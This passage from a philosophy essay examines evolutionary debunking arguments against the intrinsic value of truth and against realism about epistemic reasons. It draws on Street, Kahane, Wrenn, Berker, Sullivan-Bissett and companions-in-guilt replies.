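People who value truth may also have reasons that a genealogy cannot identify. Longworth (2021), in *Vindicating Reasons*, borrows an example from the historian Eric Hobsbawm. A community in the Peruvian Andes has disputed the ownership of some pastures since the sixteenth century, and each generation of old men has shown the boundaries to the boys. If the community did own the land, and the old men passed on what they knew, its members may know the land is theirs even if a visiting historian can find no independent evidence. Longworth argues that values can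 be similar. A genealogy starts from reasons people could have before they held a value, but some reasons may be visible only to those who already hold it. The star-gazer may see something worthwhile in knowing about the stars that nobody could explain to a villager who cares only about fruit. If so, a genealogy's failure to justify his interest does not discredit it.

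## Does an evolutionary origin undercut the value of truth?

The star-gazer can admit that no genealogy justifies his interest in the stars and still trust his sense that they are worth knowing about. A debunking argument attacks that sense directly. For the value of truth, Kahane's schema becomes:

- *Causal premise.* People believe that truth is intrinsically valuable because believing this helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.
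- *Epistemic premise.* Believing it would have helped them just as much if truth had no intrinsic value.
- *Conclusion.* People's belief that truth is intrinsically valuable is unjustified.

The epistemic premise is plausible because the value of truth plays no part in explaining who survived. An ancestor who wanted to know whether there was a tiger in the tree was less likely to die than one who didn't care. To explain this, a biologist has to mention tigers and curiosity, but not whether knowing about tigers is good in itself. This is true even if, as many realists would say, basic truths about value could not have been different, so it makes no sense to imagine truth without its value.

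Kyriacou (2011), in *Evolutionary Ruminations on ‘the Value of Knowledge Intuition’*, offers an explanation that could support the causal premise. He observes that people almost everywhere find knowledge valuable, almost involuntarily, and infers that a stable psychological mechanism is responsible. He suggests that this mechanism evolved among hunter-gatherers in the Pleistocene. People who find knowledge good will usually want it for its own sake, and the survival instinct would have directed this desire towards useful subjects, such as which mushrooms are poisonous and where the lions live. On this account, people are born valuing knowledge for its own sake and learn later that it is useful, beginning in infancy when they find that crying brings food.

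Kyriacou calls the proposal tentative and gives no direct evidence for the mechanism. Someone who wants to stay alive and can see that knowing where the lions live will help already has a reason to find out, so it is also unclear what a desire for knowledge for its own sake would add. The desire would make a difference only if, as Papineau thinks, our ancestors often failed to see how knowledge would help them. But the debunking argument does not depend on these details because, as Kahane points out, it requires only that some explanation of this kind is likely.

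Kyriacou does not draw the debunking conclusion himself. He assumes that the intuition is correct, and says that why knowledge appears valuable is a separate question from why it is valuable. He relies on David Hume's principle that we cannot deduce what ought to be from what is. He notes that wishful thinking may also have helped our ancestors, but that does not mean people ought to indulge in it. The principle blocks us from deducing, from the fact that valuing knowledge evolved, either that knowledge is valuable or that it is not. It does not block the debunking argument, which concludes that if people would have the intuition whether or not it was correct, having it is a poor reason to think it correct. Kyriacou allows in a note that philosophers who think knowledge is only instrumentally valuable could use his explanation in this way.

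### Street's dilemma

A realist might reject the epistemic premise and say that selection favoured people who could recognise real values. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that this reply fails and that realists have no better one.

Street starts from the claim that selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should repay kindness with kindness. Hardly anyone thinks a person's kindness is a reason to harm them. She thinks people inherit simpler tendencies to feel that one thing calls for another, which chimpanzees seem to share, rather than the judgements themselves. If humans had evolved like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and their considered moral views would probably be different too. In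 the case of truth, the monkeys' preference for advance information could be one of these simpler tendencies.

Street then asks realists how natural selection is related to the values they believe exist independently of anyone's attitudes. If they say there is no relation, Street argues, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Realists may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting. Street replies that reflection consists in judging some values by others, so if selection distorted all of them, the values people use to make corrections would be distorted too.

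If realists instead say there is a relation, they have to claim that people came to make certain judgements because those judgements were true and it was useful to grasp such truths. Street calls this the tracking account. On her rival "adaptive link" account, the judgements were useful because they made people respond to their circumstances in ways that led to more descendants, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. For example, people who felt that they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived.

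Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, since it does not need independent values. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator helps a creature because either could kill it, but independent values pose no such physical danger. Nor is it always useful to detect what is there, as most organisms would gain nothing from sensing very low-frequency electromagnetic waves. Finally, the adaptive link account explains more. People tend to favour their own group over outsiders, though many reject this tendency on reflection. Selection could easily have produced it, but a realist who rejects it cannot say that people have it because it is correct.

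The adaptive link account explains well why we value truth. For example, someone who feels that an open question calls for an answer looks up into the tree and sees the tiger. A defender of the tracking account has to add that getting the answer is good in itself and that our ancestors perceived this, but looking up would have saved them even if neither claim were true.

Some realists hold that values are natural facts, which can have effects, so creatures could evolve to detect them. Street grants that this makes the tracking account easier to understand, but asks how people came to identify the right natural facts with values. For truth, the obvious candidate is the fact that true beliefs help people get what they need, but this is instrumental value. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the tracking account of morality is less implausible than most philosophers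 think, and that the three main objections to it fail. Even if he is right, a realist would still have to explain what our ancestors gained by detecting that truth is good in itself.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers a single claim about value and argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false. He concludes that Darwin adds nothing to realists' existing worries about how anyone knows what is valuable. This is less reassuring when the claim is that truth is intrinsically valuable. Selection happened to lead people to the right view if the claim is true, and misled them if it is false. The star-gazer cannot tell which happened from the fact that truth seems valuable to him, because it would seem so in both cases. He may have had no better evidence before Darwin, but he had less reason to distrust the evidence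 he had.

### What the argument leaves alone

Suppose Street is right. People who care about truth may believe that truth is useful, that they value it for its own sake, and that it is valuable whatever anyone thinks. The debunking argument gives no reason to doubt the first belief, and a debunker usually has to assume it to explain why a concern for truth spread.

The argument also does not cast doubt on the psychological claim that people value truth for its own sake, since the debunker assumes that people have this attitude and tries to explain it.

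The argument does apply to the claim that truth is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks. The star-gazer's main evidence for this claim is that it seems true to him, and the argument gives him a reason to distrust that impression. He should then suspend judgement rather than reject the claim, since the argument does not show that it is false.

Truth could still be valuable for its own sake in a way that depends on people's attitudes, as Street thinks all values do. On one view of this kind, what a person has reason to do depends on what they would judge after reflecting until their judgements fitted together. The philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed. The star-gazer could apply Railton's test by learning everything biologists know about the origins of his curiosity and asking whether he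 still wants to have it. If he does, knowing about the stars is part of what is good for him, and there is no further fact that evolution could have kept him from knowing. Williams's defence of truthfulness survives in a similar way. But someone who takes this position cannot say that people who don't care about truth, and still wouldn't after full reflection, are making a mistake.

### Love and curiosity

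Parental love has an evolutionary explanation too, and learning it gives parents no reason to stop loving their children. A mother's love for her son is not based on evidence that he is more valuable than the boy next door, so losing such evidence would not affect it. As Crane might say, evolution explains why she is capable of love, but her reason for comforting her son is that he is crying. The star-gazer's curiosity is not a conclusion from evidence either, so he can keep it after learning how it evolved.

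But love also leads to beliefs, and these can be debunked. In Kahane's example, a doting mother thinks that whatever her son does is admirable. Once she notices this, she should doubt her opinion of him, though she need not love him any less. The belief that truth is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks is more like her opinion of her son than her love for him.

The comparison with a mother's love also fails because a child would suffer if his mother stopped caring about him, which gives her a reason to care that does not depend on her feelings, whereas the stars will not suffer if nobody studies them. A mother also does not expect strangers to love her son as she does, but people who value truth expect others to value it too. They blame a juror who doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty, and can point to the harm such a juror may do. They would find it harder to explain why a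 historian should not invent a charming and harmless detail about a long-dead king. Someone who says "I happen to care about truth" explains why she dislikes the invention, but not why the historian did anything wrong.

### The argument spreads

Even the reason "the child would suffer" assumes that suffering is bad, and selection can explain that belief too. Kahane argues that debunking arguments about particular values are hard to limit to those values. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, use such an argument against the common feeling that pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people is worse than diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Greene suggests that our ancestors evolved a horror of killing at close range. Singer thinks that people should set such feelings aside and follow utilitarianism, which requires equal concern for everyone.

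Kahane replies that concern for other people evolved too, and that extending a suspect concern to everybody does not make it less suspect. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic might tell him that his own yard is nothing special and he ought to count all the blades in the world. But if counting the grass in one yard is pointless, so is counting the rest.

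Anyone who uses evolution to argue that truth is valuable only as a means to pleasure or a long life faces a problem. Evolution more easily explains why people think pain is bad and survival is good than why they think truth is good. And truth is valuable as a means only if something else is valuable as an end. If the argument works against truth, it seems to work against pleasure and survival too, leaving people unjustified in believing that anything is worth having. They would then also be unjustified in believing that they ought to stop valuing truth. The philosopher Richard Joyce suggests that people could keep morality as a useful fiction, but Kahane notes that if all beliefs about value are unjustified, so is the belief that usefulness is a reason for keeping the fiction.

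Kahane does not think that anyone has completed this sweeping argument. Values vary a great deal between and within cultures, so selection cannot explain all of them equally well. He suggests that people should lose confidence in each value in proportion to evolution's influence on it. Truth might then fare better than pleasure, because there is little evidence that genes cause people to believe that truth is intrinsically valuable. But this would help only if whatever else caused the belief was better at tracking the truth about value. Suppose that villages taught their children to love truth because they needed reliable informants. The villages would have needed such informants just as much if truth had no value in itself.

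### Truth or something like it

Other doubts about the value of truth don't depend on evolution. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stich asked why anyone should prefer true beliefs to beliefs with some similar property. He took beliefs to be brain states that represent things, so whether a belief is true depends on how we match brain states with what they represent. Ordinary intuition favours one way of matching them, but there are countless others.

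Stich's example is Harry, whose plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash in the mountains. If Harry correctly believes that it leaves at 7:45, he will catch it and die. We could match beliefs to the conditions that make them true in the ordinary way, except that we swap the belief that the plane leaves at 7:45 with the belief that it leaves at 8:45. Beliefs that come out true on this scheme are "true\*". Nearly all true beliefs are also true\*, but if Harry's beliefs were true\*, he would think, in the ordinary sense, that the plane left at 8:45, and he would miss it and live. Stich thought that without an argument for preferring truth to all such alternatives, the preference was parochial.

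In *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Wrenn replies that a thing can be useful without being the most useful thing of its kind. A moped is a good way to get to work even if there are better ones. Stich's suggestion also has a practical difficulty. To know that true\* beliefs would serve him better, Harry would have to know that the plane was going to crash, and then he could save himself by staying at home.

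Wrenn nevertheless argues that truth has no instrumental value. Suppose one brand of hammer is blue and sturdy, and another is yellow and fragile. The blue hammers drive nails better, but not because they are blue. Wrenn thinks truth is like the colour. People who act on true beliefs usually get what they want, but someone who knows that aspirin cures headaches will keep the headache if a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills.

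Wrenn calls a belief about how to achieve something "helpful" if acting on it would succeed. Some false beliefs are helpful, and some true ones aren't. If a belief is helpful, success is certain whether or not the belief is true:

P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1

In philosophers' terms, helpfulness "screens off" truth from success. Wrenn concludes that truth does not cause success and so is not useful.

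Wrenn's argument would also show that sturdiness is not useful in a hammer. If a hammer would drive the nail when swung, then swinging it is certain to succeed whether or not the hammer is sturdy. Wrenn considers the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property and replies that the ordinary way of matching beliefs with what they represent is just as untidy. But the problem is that he defines helpfulness in terms of success, so it is bound to screen off everything that contributes to success. He also accepts that many useful beliefs, perhaps most, are true, so a person with a headache should still find out what is in the bottle.

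### Trivial truths

Wrenn makes a better case against the intrinsic value of truth in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*. He considers "pointless" truths, which a person would gain nothing from believing apart from whatever good there is in believing something true. One example is the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. Nobody tries to find this out, and that doesn't seem to be a mistake.

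The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig replies that people ignore pointless truths only because they have limited time and more pressing needs. He says the ideal state of mind for a being without those limits would include knowing everything. Wrenn tests this intuition by imagining two beings, one who knows everything and one who knows everything except the pointless truths. He agrees that the first seems better off, which suggests that even pointless truths have some value.

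But Wrenn thinks this value is too small to matter, because nobody ought to give up anything for it. He argues that a person who would not give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the Mona Lisa has mistaken values, but a person who would not put up with a ten-minute headache to learn a billion pointless truths does not. Yet if each truth were worth even a millionth of what it takes to make up for the headache, a billion of them would make up for it a thousand times over. Wrenn concludes that the best explanation is that pointless truths are worth nothing. The only way he sees to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that each additional truth is worth less than the one before, but then a truth's value would depend on how many others a person knew and would not be intrinsic.

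He also explains why truth seems intrinsically valuable even if it isn't. Caring about it may be good for people, because it leads to enjoyment and useful discoveries. People may also come to value a means as if it were an end, as some bureaucrats do with paperwork. Since people tend to credit their successes to being right and blame their failures on circumstances, they would come to associate truth with getting what they want. Kyriacou proposes the opposite order, in which people value knowledge for its own sake before they learn that it is useful. Finally, belief may by its nature aim at truth. If so, truth will seem good to anyone who thinks of themselves as a believer, just as checkmate seems good to a chess player during a game.

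These explanations amount to a debunking argument that doesn't rely on natural selection. They are speculative, but Kvanvig's defence of truth's intrinsic value depends on intuitions, and Wrenn needs to show only that people would probably have those intuitions even if truth had no intrinsic value.

Wrenn's test uses truths on subjects that nobody cares about, so it leaves out the kind of interest a star-gazer has in the stars. Suppose a man dies believing, wrongly, that his late brother once betrayed him, and this belief never affected anything he did or felt. Many people would say he would have been better off knowing the truth. If they are right, some truths are worth having whether or not they make any difference. Wrenn could reply that the value lies in justice to the brother, which is hard to separate from the value of knowing the truth. In either case, trivial truths are evidence against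 the claim that every truth is intrinsically valuable, but not against the claim that some are.

Some truths are too trivial to be worth knowing, but this does not show that it is all right to be wrong about them. Michael Lynch holds that, other things being equal, it is good to believe something if and only if it is true. In *Truths are Valuable, Truth isn't* (2013), Alexander auf der Straße objects that the keys on his desk are to the right of the candle, but it is hardly good for the other seven billion people to believe this. A more modest principle is that anyone who has a belief about the keys should have a true one. This principle does not require everyone to believe trivial truths, and it is closer to what people mean when they expect one another to get things right.

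Auf der Straße rejects the modest principle too, because false beliefs are sometimes useful. For example, a poor climber who wrongly thinks the summit is within reach may get higher than one who knows it isn't. But as Wrenn points out, something can be intrinsically valuable even if other things sometimes outweigh it. The climber may be better off overall with the false belief, although it would be better in one respect if the belief were true.

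### Horwich's explanation

Horwich, who suggested that societies teach a general concern for truth because a simple rule works best, also has a theory of truth that would make it surprising if truth had any value of its own. According to this theory, "minimalism", there is nothing more to truth than the fact that the belief that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other belief. On this view, the word "true" is useful mainly for generalising, as in "everything she told me was true".

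Lynch objects that minimalism makes the value of truth hard to explain. For Horwich, "it is good to have true beliefs" only sums up an endless list of principles, such as that it is good to believe that snow is white if and only if snow is white, and good to believe that Socrates was a philosopher if and only if he was one. The natural reason to accept the whole list is that it is good to have true beliefs, but minimalists can't give this reason because for them it only restates the list.

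Auf der Straße replies that Lynch has the explanation backwards. If someone takes a pill because they believe it will cure them, and it does, they recover because the pill cures the illness, and the explanation need not mention truth. People notice many such cases and generalise. So particular truths are valuable, but truth is not a further thing with value of its own. This explains well why truth is useful, but not why anyone should want it where it is of no use.

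According to Lee's *Horwich on the Value of Truth* (2020), Horwich thinks that people morally ought to want their beliefs to be true. He does not think this requirement is part of the concept of truth, and in *Is truth a normative concept?* (2018) he argues against philosophers, including Lynch, who think the concept itself implies what people should aim for. Lee agrees with Horwich about the concept, but thinks the requirement belongs to the standards of good thinking rather than to morality.

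This disagreement affects how far the debunking argument applies. If the requirement is moral, it is as vulnerable to the argument as other moral beliefs. The usefulness of teaching it explains why people accept it, but does not show that they are right to follow it when doing so does no good. If Lee is right, the value of truth depends on whether an evolutionary explanation undermines our standards of evidence, which needs a separate argument.

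### Giving up truth because of the evidence

Suppose these arguments convince the star-gazer to stop valuing truth. If he only stops believing that truth is intrinsically valuable, he is not being inconsistent. He reached that conclusion by following the evidence, and he can go on following evidence elsewhere because doing so is useful. He may even go on caring about truth for its own sake, since Wrenn does not advise anyone to care less.

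Some philosophers think people should follow the evidence whether or not truth is valuable. Bjelde (2020), in *Anything but the truth*, argues that evidential support explains what makes beliefs justified or rational at least as well as any connection with truth does. A clairvoyant's beliefs might be likely to be true, for example, but Bjelde thinks they are not justified if the clairvoyant has no evidence for them. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, argues that the value of truth explains some standards for belief, but that others come from the proper working of the mechanisms that form beliefs. He also denies that these standards depend on truth's usefulness to communities, because then there would be no satisfactory account of what a person alone on a desert island ought to believe. If Bjelde or Gélineau is right, the star-gazer should follow the evidence even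 while doubting the value of truth.

The star-gazer is in a more awkward position if he stops caring whether his beliefs are true at all. He can use a value to conclude that he should give it up without contradicting himself. But although the evidence may have led him to his decision, it would no longer be his reason for keeping to it. If a friend later found a mistake in Street's argument, he would have no motive to reconsider his view, because he wouldn't care whether it was true.

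He might instead decide to value truth only when it is useful. But knowing whether truth is intrinsically valuable is of little practical use to him, so by his new standard he may have wasted his effort in finding out. This illustrates Street's point that people can question one value only by relying on others. While the star-gazer was weighing the arguments against the value of truth, he had to care whether they were right. His caring does not prove that the answer was worth having, since the man who counts grass also cares about his results.

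## Does an evolutionary origin undercut our standards of evidence?

Even if the star-gazer stops believing that truth is valuable, he may keep following the evidence. But he then assumes that evidence gives people reasons to believe things. Every observed tiger ate meat, and most people would agree that this is a reason to believe the next one will. Natural selection probably helps explain why this seems obvious, since people who expected the next tiger to be harmless were less likely to survive.

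The tiger example comes from Street's *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), which extends her argument about values to reasons for belief. Street argues against realists about epistemic reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of believing something because they bear on whether it is true. These realists hold that the observations in the example are a reason to expect the next tiger to eat meat, whatever anyone thinks or wants. On their view, a man who saw no connection would be mistaken, even if nothing else he thought committed him to seeing one.

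Other standards of evidence are conceivable. A gambler who has watched ten reds in a row may feel that black is due. A creature could reason the same way about tigers, treating each one that eats meat as a reason to expect that the next won't. Realists say that people's standards are correct and this creature's would not be. But if selection gave people their standards, realists have to explain why it favoured the correct ones.

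The obvious explanation is that creatures with bad standards get eaten. To see how far this goes, it helps to separate two claims, as Street does:

- The observations make it more likely that the next tiger will eat meat.
- Because they make it more likely, they are a reason to believe it.

Selection can explain why people are right about what is likely. Those who expected tigers to go on eating meat survived because tigers did go on eating meat. A biologist explaining their survival has to mention that fact, but not that anyone had a *reason* to expect it. An animal that learned to avoid tigers without any idea of reasons would have lived just as long. So an evolutionary origin does little to discredit the prediction about tigers, and Street's challenge is to the further claim that people had a reason to make it.

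A fact can also make a claim more likely to be true without giving someone a reason to believe it. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a seminar handout that sets out and criticises Street's argument, gives the example of fingerprints on a murder weapon. They make it more likely that their owner is the murderer, but they give no reason to believe this to someone abroad who has never heard of the case. A realist could therefore reject Street's account of what makes something a reason. Street could reply that, whatever account replaces hers, realists would still need to explain how people came to accept the right one.

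### Street's dilemma about belief

Street asks realists whether they accept that a state of mind counts as a belief only if the person treats whatever they think bears on its truth as a reason for or against it, and argues that either answer creates a problem for them.

Street illustrates the account with a man called Ben. He grants that the moon has no water and that this makes intelligent life there unlikely, but he does not think this is a reason to believe there is none. The only reasons he recognises concern what would be amusing. When Ben announces that there is intelligent life on the moon, Street thinks he does not believe it, and so has not made a mistake about the reasons for his belief. If the account is correct, then, no believer can go badly wrong about whether evidence gives reasons. Street concludes that these reasons are not independent of believers, since treating evidence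 as a reason is part of being a believer.

Realists who reject the account have to allow that a creature could have real beliefs and be completely indifferent to evidence. People would then be lucky not to be like that, unless something explains why selection led them to the right standards. As in her argument about value, Street says realists must either accept a coincidence or suppose that our ancestors survived because they detected independent truths about reasons. She thinks the better scientific explanation is that responding to evidence kept them alive.

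Evers (2015), in *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons*, argues that neither answer does realists much harm. The handout supports him on Ben, who could have a false belief about reasons even if he has no beliefs about life on the moon. Suppose Ben listens to philosophers discuss whether the lack of water is a reason to believe that the moon is lifeless, weighs their arguments, and wrongly concludes that it is not. He has treated evidence on *this* question as giving him reasons, so Street's account counts his conclusion as a real belief.

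On Street's account, someone who ignored evidence on every subject would have no beliefs at all, and so no mistaken ones. But this would not show that reasons depend on believers. Similarly, even if nobody can believe that it is both raining and not raining in the same place at the same time, it does not follow that such weather is impossible because of how people think.

Street could say that people have reason to follow evidence because they need beliefs to act at all, or because beliefs help them get what they want. The handout's objection is that a person can need beliefs in general without needing one on every question. A patient needs beliefs about everyday things such as trains and breakfast, but could perhaps get by without a real belief about her chances of recovery. Her general need for beliefs would then not explain why the doctor's figures on her recovery give her a reason to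 form one.

### Why we ask whether it is true

The strongest support for the account of belief that Street uses is something people can observe in themselves. If you wonder whether to believe that the next tiger will eat meat, you can settle the matter only by asking whether it will. If someone offers you a thousand pounds to believe that the tiger is a vegetarian, you may wish you believed it, but the money won't persuade you. Philosophers call this "transparency", because asking what to believe leads immediately to asking what is true. Nishi Shah, who described it in 2003, thinks it is part of what it is to decide what to believe, not just a quirk of human minds.

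Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, argues that transparency is a fact about human minds that could have been otherwise. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) She first criticises the view that transparency exists because belief by its nature aims at truth. People can weigh one aim against another, as when a runner who intends to run five kilometres runs only three because she also wants to finish an essay. If truth were an aim of this kind, a writer with strong evidence that her partner was unfaithful could weigh truth against her peace of mind and decide not to believe he was unfaithful until she had finished her paper. But once she concludes that he is unfaithful, she already believes it.

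Other philosophers say that belief is subject to a rule that people may believe something only if it is true. Sullivan-Bissett replies that this rule only permits people to believe truths, so someone who discovered that something was true would be free to believe it or not, and people don't have that freedom. She also rejects a stricter rule requiring people to believe every truth, because it would demand too much.

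Her own explanation is biological. A state is a belief if it disposes a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were true. This definition allows a creature to form beliefs for money, but humans can't do so deliberately because of how they evolved. The mechanisms that produce human beliefs have the function of producing ones that match the facts, just as the mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin has the function of producing a pattern that matches its surroundings. Ancestors with such belief-forming mechanisms acted more successfully and left more descendants. When people consider what to believe, their brains automatically attend only to evidence. This does not imply that human beliefs are mostly true, since things can often fail to perform their function, as most sperm fail to fertilise an egg.

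If she is right, transparency does not support Street's account of belief, because a creature with a different history could have real beliefs without caring about evidence. But realists then have to explain why evolution made people responsive to the right considerations.

Nicole Dular and Nikki Fortier offered a similar explanation in 2021 to defend pragmatism, the view that the benefits of a belief can be a reason to hold it. Suppose Jungkook's wrist will heal faster if Jungkook believes, against the medical evidence, that it will heal within three months. Dular and Fortier think Jungkook should believe it. Evidentialists hold that only evidence can give reasons for belief, and transparency seems to support them. If the benefits were a reason, we would expect Jungkook to be able to act on it, but Jungkook can't.

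Dular and Fortier answer that evolution did not equip people to recognise every kind of reason. An ancestor who wondered whether there was a tiger over the hill did better by considering only the evidence. A mind that switched between evidence and benefits would need another system to control the switching. They think such a system is too complex to have evolved for the few cases where it would help. This is a debunking argument, since people would ignore the benefits of a belief whether or not those benefits were reasons. If it succeeds, evidentialists can no longer appeal to transparency, but pragmatists still have to show that their own view is right.

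In *Debunking Doxastic Transparency*, Sullivan-Bissett (2022) objects that Dular and Fortier's account overstates how strongly the mind aims at truth. People form flattering opinions of themselves and deceive themselves about painful facts, and she thinks many of these errors are adaptive. The same mechanisms could therefore have two functions, producing true beliefs in most circumstances and comforting ones when the truth would do psychological damage. She says that if Dular and Fortier claim only that *conscious deliberation* ignores the benefits of a belief, as one of their footnotes suggests, they are repeating her own explanation.

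Her examples are weaker than she suggests, because later studies of positive illusions do not clearly show that the benefit comes from the error. But the objection does little to weaken Dular and Fortier's defence of pragmatism, which concerns only conscious deliberation. They need evolution to explain why people cannot decide to believe something for its benefits, and evolution can explain this even if wishful thinking affects people's beliefs without their noticing.

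Denying that belief is essentially tied to truth does not establish pragmatism either. Kate Nolfi, whom Sullivan-Bissett discusses, imagines a person called Bella who would benefit greatly from believing that 2343 is prime, though it is divisible by three. Nolfi thinks the function of beliefs is to guide action, not to be true. But she still criticises Bella's belief, because the habit of forming beliefs this way would usually get Bella into trouble.

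### Are our standards right by coincidence?

In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) argues that realists can explain why evolution led people to true judgements about reasons without supposing that our ancestors detected those truths. Suppose a friend tells you she intends to stay at home tomorrow because she is ill, and she does. Her intention explains both your judgement that she would stay and her staying, although neither caused the other. Likewise, a "third factor" could explain why a judgement about reasons was useful and also make it true.

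For tigers, the third factor could be that their diet is regular, so the ones people have seen are a good guide to the rest. This explains why ancestors who relied on past observations survived. It plausibly also explains why those observations give people a reason to expect other tigers to eat meat. If so, it is no coincidence that selection favoured a correct standard, even though reasons themselves never affected anyone's survival.

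This explanation works less well for the intrinsic value of truth, since being useful does not make truth good in itself. But most people would find it odd to say that past tigers are an excellent guide to future ones yet give us no reason to expect anything about them.

Street has two objections to explanations of this type. First, realists have to know that being a good guide is what makes something a reason, and evolution influenced this judgement too. Second, they assume the standards in dispute. She compares them to a man who sees six chairs, a laptop and a table, and concludes that evolution must have made him good at recognising furniture. He would do better to argue that creatures can bump into objects or be eaten by them, so those that detected them accurately were more likely to survive. Street admits that this argument also relies on what people have learned by perception, but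 thinks it gives some support to trusting perception.

Berker doubts that an evolutionary origin undercuts our standards of evidence. He imagines a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, with a story halfway through about how people checked books of this sort and destroyed the inaccurate ones. Nobody should trust the book more because of this story, and he thinks the argument about bumping into objects is no better. Even if humans had not evolved, it would still be hard to check our most basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on them.

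Street's own view is also open to her objections. She holds that a person's reasons are whatever fits with their own deepest judgements about reasons. People can therefore be mostly right about their own reasons, because their judgements partly determine what those reasons are. But suppose Ada judges that a neighbour has a reason to expect the next tiger to eat meat. On Street's view, whether Ada is right depends on the neighbour's attitudes, not hers. Street could reply that Ada works out her neighbour's reasons from his attitudes, but Ada would then need to know that reasons depend on attitudes, and evolution presumably influenced that judgement too. Street thinks she can establish that reasons depend on attitudes without assuming anything about which reasons people have, but Berker points out that she relies on such assumptions, for example when she decides which of a person's conflicting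 judgements is deepest.

Berker therefore recommends that realists consider judgements one at a time. Evolution may have led people astray with the gambler's feeling that black is due, and towards the truth with the judgement about tigers. Other judgements may be by-products of a general ability to reason, as the rules of probability theory probably are. People have to rely on their present standards to sort judgements this way, but Street has to rely on present standards too.

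Berker also finds a gap in Street's evolutionary story. If judgements about reasons were useful only because they led people to act, it is unclear why selection did not produce the motivation without the judgement. A cautious animal can expect tigers to eat meat without thinking about its reasons for expecting this. Sperber's account of argument suggests that people make judgements about evidence because they need to tell suspicious listeners what supports their claims.

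### Can the debunker still argue?

Critics of debunking have a different reply, called "companions in guilt". It began as a defence of morality against error theorists, who hold that there are no moral facts because moral reasons would have to apply to people regardless of what they want, and no reason could. Terence Cuneo, in *The Normative Web* (2007), replies that reasons for belief have the same supposedly objectionable features. A man who would be happier thinking the earth is flat still has reason to think it is round. If these features rule out moral facts, they also rule out facts about what people have reason to believe. Cuneo holds that there are such facts about belief, and concludes that the argument against moral facts fails.

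Cuneo defends the claim that there are reasons for belief by arguing that anyone who denied it would either contradict themselves by giving reasons for their view or give none, in which case nobody would have to take the view seriously. An evolutionary debunker seems to face the same problem. Selection influenced people's judgements about evidence as well as about morality, and the conclusion that a belief is *unjustified* is a judgement about evidence. If the debunking argument discredited all judgements about evidence, it would discredit its own conclusion.

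Cowie (2016), in *Good news for moral error theorists*, replies by considering what reasons for belief might be. If they are only evidential support, such as the support that past tigers give to a prediction about the next one, an error theorist can accept that they exist without accepting that anyone must do anything about them. They are then too unlike moral reasons to help defend moral reasons. If they are something more than evidential support, an error theorist can deny that they exist and still offer evidence for this view, which is all that an argument needs.

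Later, in a book, Cowie developed the idea that reasons for belief are only "institutional", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*. Chess gives players a reason to move bishops diagonally, but it gives no such reason to people who are not playing. If evidence is like this, a debunker can tell anyone who cares about evidence that a moral belief lacks support, but cannot say that people have a reason to heed evidence whatever they care about.

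Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, denies that the two kinds of reason differ in this way. He argues that, on error theorists' own account of moral reasons, these apply regardless of anyone's aims if and only if reasons for belief do. The careless juror does not settle the matter, because people can blame him for the harm he may do. The man who believes in a flat earth is a better test, and it is less clear that he is doing anything wrong if his belief affects nobody.

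Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, argues that nobody can coherently deny that reasons for belief apply regardless of people's aims. He compares the denial to the philosopher G. E. Moore's example of a person who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it." It seems similarly absurd to say "All the evidence shows that it is raining, but that is no reason for me to believe it." The comparison is apt, but Moore's sentence may well be true even though it is absurd to say, since people often fail to notice rain. If Cowie's view is absurd to assert in the same way, it could be true as well.

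Street thinks that reasons for belief, like reasons for action, depend on people's attitudes. Accepting this comparison lets her give reasons for her view, without contradicting herself, to anyone who shares her standards. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, finds that this limits whom she can convince. Street's argument assumes that scientists should prefer simpler and clearer hypotheses, and that people who accept certain claims should accept what those claims make very likely. On her own view, only people whose attitudes commit them to these standards are bound by them.

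Guardo imagines a woman, Shannon, who usually believes what the evidence makes likely but thinks she should not draw a conclusion if it would make her severely depressed. She has real beliefs, since she follows the evidence on nearly everything else. Shannon is a realist about values, and concluding that most of her values are mistaken would depress her. When Street argues that realism leads to that conclusion, Shannon's standards do not require her to accept it, so she has no reason to give up her realism.

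Street claimed that her argument would succeed from every possible point of view. Guardo thinks she has to give up this claim, though she loses little, because actual realists accept the standards she relies on. She can still argue with them, but she cannot say that Shannon is making a mistake.

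## Does evolution give us reason to distrust all our beliefs?

Street accepts that natural selection made our ancestors good at predicting what tigers do, but the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga questions even that. He argues that if nature is all there is and our minds evolved, we have good reason to doubt our memory, perception and reasoning, and therefore to doubt that our minds evolved.

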